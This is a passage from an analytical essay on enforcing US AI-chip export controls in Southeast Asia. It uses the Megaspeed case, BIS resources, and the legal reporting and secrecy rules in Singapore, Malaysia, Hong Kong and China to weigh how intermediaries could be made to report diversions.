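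Nvidia's internal list did not stop the shipments. Shipping records show that hardware worth more than $800 million reached a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia between October 2025 and February 2026, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*. Most of it was listed as containing Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. Bloomberg had earlier counted $787 million, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two figures probably describe largely the same shipments, so adding them together would be wrong.

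Nvidia's general counsel said in November that the "voluntary block remains in place", but the company has not explained why the shipments continued. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance. The shipments may have been legal, because before November 2026 most sales to Malaysia needed no licence unless the buyer belonged to a company from China or another restricted country. Investigators are examining, among other things, whether Megaspeed did.

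The no-sell list was also private. Nvidia disclosed it only in November 2026, and Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that a supplier can cut off a customer without public notice. The server makers, carriers and banks that handled the later shipments may not have known about it. They would have known Megaspeed was restricted if it had been on BIS's Entity List, a public list that banks and carriers routinely check customers against. Companies on that list need a licence to receive goods under US export controls, and BIS usually refuses it.

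BIS added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the visit in Singapore. The listing followed about two weeks of publicity over an affair between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). American officials suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, an accusation China calls "groundless". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had complained publicly that Megaspeed wasn't on the list. Senator Maria Cantwell had accused the Commerce Department of delay despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

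The reason for the delay is disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The joint statement does not mention a pause, and its stated aim is to correct inaccurate reporting. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence on the case. Investigators sometimes avoid a public listing that would warn a suspect, which could be an innocent reason for some of the delay. However, BIS and the police had already visited Megaspeed, so a listing would have given it little further warning.

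The evidence may also have been weaker in 2025 than it looks now. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, and that investigations continue. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls, and that Huang left in August 2025. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

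Even the effect of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues in Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the listing will do almost nothing, because BIS left out a designation that would have extended its controls to more foreign-made products. Tom's Hardware replies that a separate rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made, and that BIS will presumably refuse Megaspeed's licence applications. Tom's Hardware seems to be right about the most advanced chips, which matter most.

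The authority did not lack information, which matters for the design of a reporting duty. It had found the suspicious activity itself, requested the supplier's records and interviewed the chief executive. A report from Megaspeed's bank in July 2025 might have added useful detail, but the officials receiving it had already opened a case and had not stopped the shipments. BIS could also have quietly notified Nvidia and the server makers that they needed a licence to supply Megaspeed, which would have made Nvidia's voluntary block legally binding.

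### What BIS can handle

Part of the problem is that BIS is small. It has fewer than 600 employees to handle licences, rules and enforcement for every kind of controlled product. Congress gave it about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before. In 2025 one export control officer, based in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia.

Reading reports would not be the main expense. Suppose intermediaries sent BIS the 836 reports a year from the earlier example, and an analyst needed two days to check each one against licences and company registers. BIS would need eight analysts. At $200,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $1.6 million a year, or less than 1% of the budget. If an excessive fine led intermediaries to file 10,000 reports a year, BIS would need about 90 analysts, at a cost of $18 million.

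Visits are harder to expand. BIS completed about 1,500 checks on users worldwide in the 2023 fiscal year, covering goods from machine tools to aircraft parts. If half of the 836 reports required a visit, those visits would equal more than a quarter of that total, and many would be in the region that had one officer. Under the Senate's whistleblower bill, fines would eventually pay for some of this, but until then BIS would have to fund the programme from its existing budget.

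Money alone would not ensure that the government acts on reports. Before the Megaspeed listing, BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters reported in June that the government was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. There may be good diplomatic reasons for the delay, but a bank that files a careful report on one of those companies will see nothing happen and may put less care into its next report.

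British money-laundering law treats official silence as consent. A bank that wants to carry out a suspicious transaction can ask the National Crime Agency to approve it. If the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank may proceed without committing the main money-laundering offences. If the agency does refuse, it normally has another 31 days to act before the bank may go ahead. Banks have sent many weak requests to protect themselves, which can obscure the serious ones.

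A similar rule would legally protect the agent in releasing the $12 million if BIS did not object within seven working days, which the Johor escrow contract can't do. Officials would have to decide while the servers were still in Los Angeles. They could still let the deadline pass, as they might have done with Megaspeed, but a dated report on file would allow Congress to ask them why.

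## Intermediaries and evidence outside the reach of one country's law

Congress can ask BIS why it ignored a report, but it may be unable to make a foreign firm file one. Suppose the parties to the Johor deal choose an escrow agent in Singapore and an inspector in Malaysia, and the trading firm pays the deposit through a bank in Hong Kong. The agent, the inspector and the bank have no offices in the United States.

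American courts presume that an act of Congress applies only within the United States unless it clearly says otherwise. Congress could say otherwise, and General Prohibition 10 already applies to a Singaporean agent that knowingly services a diversion of American chips. But US officials can't enter the agent's office to read its files, and they can collect a fine only if it has money or business they can reach. A foreign firm can usually turn down a deal without breaking its own country's law, but giving a customer's secrets to another government may be a crime.

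### How a lie to a supplier becomes an offence in Singapore

In February 2025 a Singaporean minister told Parliament that the country is not legally obliged to enforce other states' unilateral export controls, as CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties* reports. Singapore's own law on strategic goods follows controls that many countries have agreed on. In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but added that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around them, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

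Singapore does prosecute fraud. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes charges against three senior officers of the Aperia group, a Singaporean cloud business. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty, according to Business Today.

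Since the offence is the lie, prosecutors shouldn't need to prove that anybody broke American export law. That law still matters indirectly, because it gives suppliers a reason to ask who will use the servers.

The fraud charges also led to money-laundering charges. Police allege that one officer put about S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million. In November 2026 they charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over 917 servers that two other companies had bought from Aperia in 41 transactions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that, according to police, he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from Aperia's fraud. If the charges succeed, a firm further down the supply chain could commit an offence in Singapore without lying to any supplier.

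The law behind the laundering charges also requires the escrow agent in Singapore to report suspected links to serious crime, a duty most American escrow agents lack. Anyone who learns in the course of business of reasonable grounds to suspect that property is connected with serious crime must tell the Suspicious Transaction Reporting Office, which is part of the police. A company can be fined up to S$500,000 for failing to report, and the law protects it against claims for breach of confidence if it does. The agent must therefore report if it suspects that the Johor buyer lied about its owners to the manufacturer. Singapore's police then decide whether to pass the information to BIS.

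This duty matters because so much of the paperwork is in Singapore. CNA notes that Nvidia billed about 22% of its quarterly revenue there in early 2025, but less than 1% came from products physically delivered there. The agent may therefore hold the contract and the money for servers that never enter the country.

The approach fails when nobody lies. A buyer that tells the manufacturer it will rent servers to anyone who pays, and then rents 120 of them to a Shenzhen company, may break the November 2026 rule without committing fraud.

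### Records in the wrong country

Dell says it stopped all sales and support to Aperia International in February 2025 because of "unauthorized diversion concerns". By then, Aperia had allegedly been misleading suppliers for 15 months. Police arrested Aperia's chief executive that February, so Dell may have acted on its own suspicion or reacted to the arrest. Dell's statement doesn't mention telling any authority. Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip that didn't come from any government, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

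Police in Singapore knew that the servers they were investigating had gone on to Malaysia, but not whether they had stayed there. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said his officials had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked the United States and Malaysia for records.

Some of the missing evidence was in China. Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* reports that Bloomberg found filings in which a Shanghai company had used as collateral 22 servers with Nvidia H800 chips that Dell had sold to Aperia. Reuters searched a credit registry run by China's central bank and found up to 764 servers and modules, worth $270 million, backing financing for companies linked to Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China* notes that these records don't establish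 that the chips were banned or how they entered the country. Lenders file such records to protect their claim on the machines, as the bank in the Johor deal would. A lender in Shanghai may therefore know where a diverted server is and have no reason to object to the diversion.

### Malaysia's seizures and its missing list

Malaysia has a rule that looks more like a reporting duty for chips. Anyone planning to export advanced AI chips, or to ship them through the country, must notify the trade ministry at least 30 days ahead if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect a restricted use, according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026). The standard resembles the one for American banks, but the notice comes before the shipment instead of up to 30 days after the suspicion. The rule is weak because it applies to the people moving the chips,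 and smugglers won't report themselves. It doesn't clearly cover inspectors, lenders or escrow agents.

Malaysian customs officers have had to find suspected smuggling through inspections, which uncovered two shipments of servers in 2026. On 5 June they seized 72 servers, worth RM52.9 million and listed in the shipping papers as "computer components", in a warehouse at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that they seized another 30, worth about $12.2 million, on 15 October. Customs called in the firms that had handled the two shipments. It suspects one syndicate in at least five cases, with seizures totalling more than RM100 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*.

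The Malaysian government knows much less about chips that stay in the country. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he has asked Washington for a list of importers. BIS should have many of the names from licence applications and exporters' monthly reports.

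Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processors under US controls that they import. A data-centre bill should reach Parliament in 2027. An analyst points out in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* that most operators have promised their clients confidentiality, and those that only provide the building may not know who uses the machines. Unless the law overrides those promises, the ministry will learn how many processors there are but not who uses them.

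Even a customer list might not lead to a prosecution. On 12 November, reporters asked Johari about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. He said he couldn't see what law applied if a company bought processors for its own data centres (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Six days later, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix. Johari was still asking for shipping manifests that would show a re-export.

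### Laws that punish disclosure

Bank secrecy is the mildest obstacle. Singapore's Banking Act forbids a bank to disclose customer information except in listed circumstances. The bank can make the suspicious transaction report that local law requires, but it can't simply send the same file to BIS. Hong Kong's courts follow *Tournier*, which allows disclosure under legal compulsion, but a foreign order may not count. In *X AG v A Bank* (1983), an English judge stopped the London branch of an American bank from handing over customers' records under a New York subpoena.

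A customer can waive this kind of secrecy by agreeing to disclosure in the account terms, but not China's rules, which protect the state's control over the information. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval, even if the data isn't secret. A serious breach can lead to a fine of up to 5 million yuan, about $750,000, and the loss of the firm's business licence. A 2018 law on judicial assistance also requires approval before anyone in China gives evidence for a foreign criminal case. So a lender in Shanghai could break the law by emailing BIS the serial numbers of its collateral, even if journalists had already published them.

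Two other measures penalise compliance with foreign restrictions. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to help carry out another state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or companies, and lets the victims sue. The Commerce Ministry's rules of the same year cover foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from trading normally with a third country. A Chinese company affected by such a law must tell the ministry within 30 days. The ministry can then order people not to comply with the law, and a company that loses business because somebody complied anyway can claim damages.

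The Shenzhen company that can't rent servers in Johor because of an American rule seems to fit that description, since Malaysia is a third country. Chinese law would then impose its own reporting duty, aimed at the opposite result. Chinese officials and courts would decide whether chip controls are "improper" or "discriminatory", and a bank can't safely predict their answer.

### A payment from Shenzhen

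Suppose that in the invented deal, a company in Shenzhen sends the Hong Kong trading firm $12.5 million on 28 May. The firm then pays $12 million to the escrow agent in Singapore and the $480,000 arrangement fee to the lender. The trading firm's bank in Hong Kong can see that almost all the money came from the mainland.

The Hong Kong bank makes dollar payments abroad through an account at an American bank in New York, its correspondent. The correspondent sees the two outgoing payments but may not see the first payment, because Hong Kong has its own system for clearing dollars locally. The correspondent may therefore never learn the fact that would most interest BIS.

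Hong Kong law requires anyone who suspects that property is connected with a serious offence to report it to the Joint Financial Intelligence Unit, run by police and customs officers. Conduct abroad counts if it would be a serious offence had it happened in Hong Kong. Deceiving the manufacturer about who owns the buyer would probably qualify, but the bank has never seen what the buyer told the manufacturer. As far as the bank knows, a Shenzhen company is investing in a Malaysian data centre, which is legal under Hong Kong law.

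The correspondent is more likely to notice a problem. It could ask the Hong Kong bank what the $12 million is for and where it came from. If the account terms allow disclosure, the Hong Kong bank can answer from its own files, and the correspondent must report to FinCEN if the answer is suspicious. China's Data Security Law does not generally apply in Hong Kong, but it is much less clear whether the bank could share ownership records held at its Shenzhen branch. Article 36 of the law mentions foreign courts and law-enforcement agencies, not foreign banks, but the Hong Kong bank would know that the correspondent might pass its answer to FinCEN.

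Suppose the bank earns $20,000 a year from the trading firm and $40 million from business that needs the correspondent account. If refusing to answer creates even a 2% chance of losing that account, the expected loss is $800,000. Answering from the Shenzhen files risks a fine of nearly that much, and possibly the branch's licence. Closing the trading firm's account costs the bank least, but the firm can then open an account elsewhere without BIS having learned anything.

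### What each lever can compel

| Lever | What it can compel | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|
| Access to dollar payments | Records from a foreign bank with an American correspondent, once an investigation exists | An unprompted report, or records from a firm with no American account |
| Trade blacklist | Suppliers to get a licence before sending controlled goods to the listed company | Disclosure of anything |
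| Conditions in contracts | Disclosure by everyone who signs | Disclosure that a state forbids, or anything from a stranger to the deal |
| Agreements between authorities | An answer to a request that the agreement covers | A quick answer, or evidence that neither authority can get |
| Standards against weapons financing | Freezing the assets of people and organisations on UN lists | Action against a company that only the United States restricts |

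*Dollar payments* give the US government the most leverage. The Treasury and Justice departments can subpoena a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States, and since 2021 they have been able to demand records of any account at the bank. A court can't cancel the subpoena solely because complying would break foreign secrecy law. If the bank refuses, the government can order American banks to close its correspondent accounts. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records in an investigation of payments for North Korea. One of them had no American branch, only a correspondent account. But prosecutors must already know which bank to ask, so a subpoena can't replace the report that starts a case.

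Blacklisting would frighten a host or server dealer that depends on American chips. It would trouble an escrow agent much less, because the agent doesn't buy chips, although its bank might drop it. The November 2026 rule also exposes whole countries to penalties. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department says it could respond with import restrictions if a government tolerates evasion. Nvidia has reportedly stopped all server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which cites the Financial Times. The halt blocks honest buyers as well as smugglers, and leaves neither group with anything to report.

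Contracts are more precise. After reports that its servers had turned up in Shanghai, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte matched the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer and said it would drop the customer if it confirmed a breach of contract, according to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*. In Johor, the manufacturer could refuse to ship until the buyer, escrow agent, inspector and reseller all agree that each may report listed facts to BIS. The clause should also require the trading firm to let its bank answer questions about the deposit. The clause would deal with ordinary confidentiality in Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong, but not with records in mainland China.

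*Agreements between authorities* work only if both sides use them. Singapore's police opened an investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025, but learned of the American one only when BIS officials came to inspect that June, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Singapore then asked for American help getting records from Super Micro, and says it has received little despite repeated requests. According to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*, Super Micro says it has engaged with every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed was never its customer. Wong says the two governments are working on a way to share information so that America can do its own enforcement.

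Evidence is harder to obtain from Hong Kong, which suspended its agreement with the United States on legal assistance in criminal cases in August 2020, after the United States had ended or suspended other agreements with Hong Kong. Singapore's law generally bars assistance over conduct that would not be an offence there, so an American request should describe the false statement to the supplier as well as the missing licence.

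*International standards against financing weapons* are of limited use here because they are tied to UN sanctions. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the main rules against money laundering, tells countries to freeze the assets of anyone the UN Security Council has listed over the North Korean or Iranian weapons programmes. Since 2020 it has also expected banks to assess their exposure to "proliferation financing", which it defines as breaching or evading those sanctions. The bank in Hong Kong would therefore have to freeze the Shenzhen company's money if the company were a front for a listed North Korean organisation, but the standard would not apply if it were an ordinary AI developer.

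Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to control materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. But its main purpose is to keep such weapons from non-state groups, and the Chinese military is not one. China can also veto any resolution that would list its companies.

### Enforcing another country's policy

One can object that all the American levers make private firms carry out a foreign policy their own state has not adopted. Johari replied bluntly on behalf of chip buyers in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*: "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip." That answer is fair to the company in Johor, which knows the terms and can decide not to buy, and to an escrow agent or inspector that accepts them for a fee.

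The reporting duty is much less fair to the bank in Hong Kong, which bought no chips and agreed to nothing. The bank can refuse only by giving up most international business in dollars. Reversing the countries is a useful test. In October 2025 China announced controls on some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of its rare earths, which it later suspended. If Beijing had also told a bank in Ohio to report customers who bought such goods, few members of Congress would have considered that ordinary compliance.

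A government can remove much of the objection by adopting its own rule, as Malaysia did with its chip permits. Malaysia acted under American pressure, so its consent was not entirely free. But Malaysian officials administer the permits, Malaysian courts can hear challenges, and Parliament can change the law.

Washington would therefore do better to ask foreign banks and escrow agents to report to their own authorities, and to limit its threats over dollar payments to conduct that is a crime in both countries, such as forging an end-user certificate. This would make some diversions harder to catch. If a Shenzhen company rented servers in Johor without deceiving anyone, BIS could pursue the host and its supplier, but the bank in Hong Kong could keep processing the rent.
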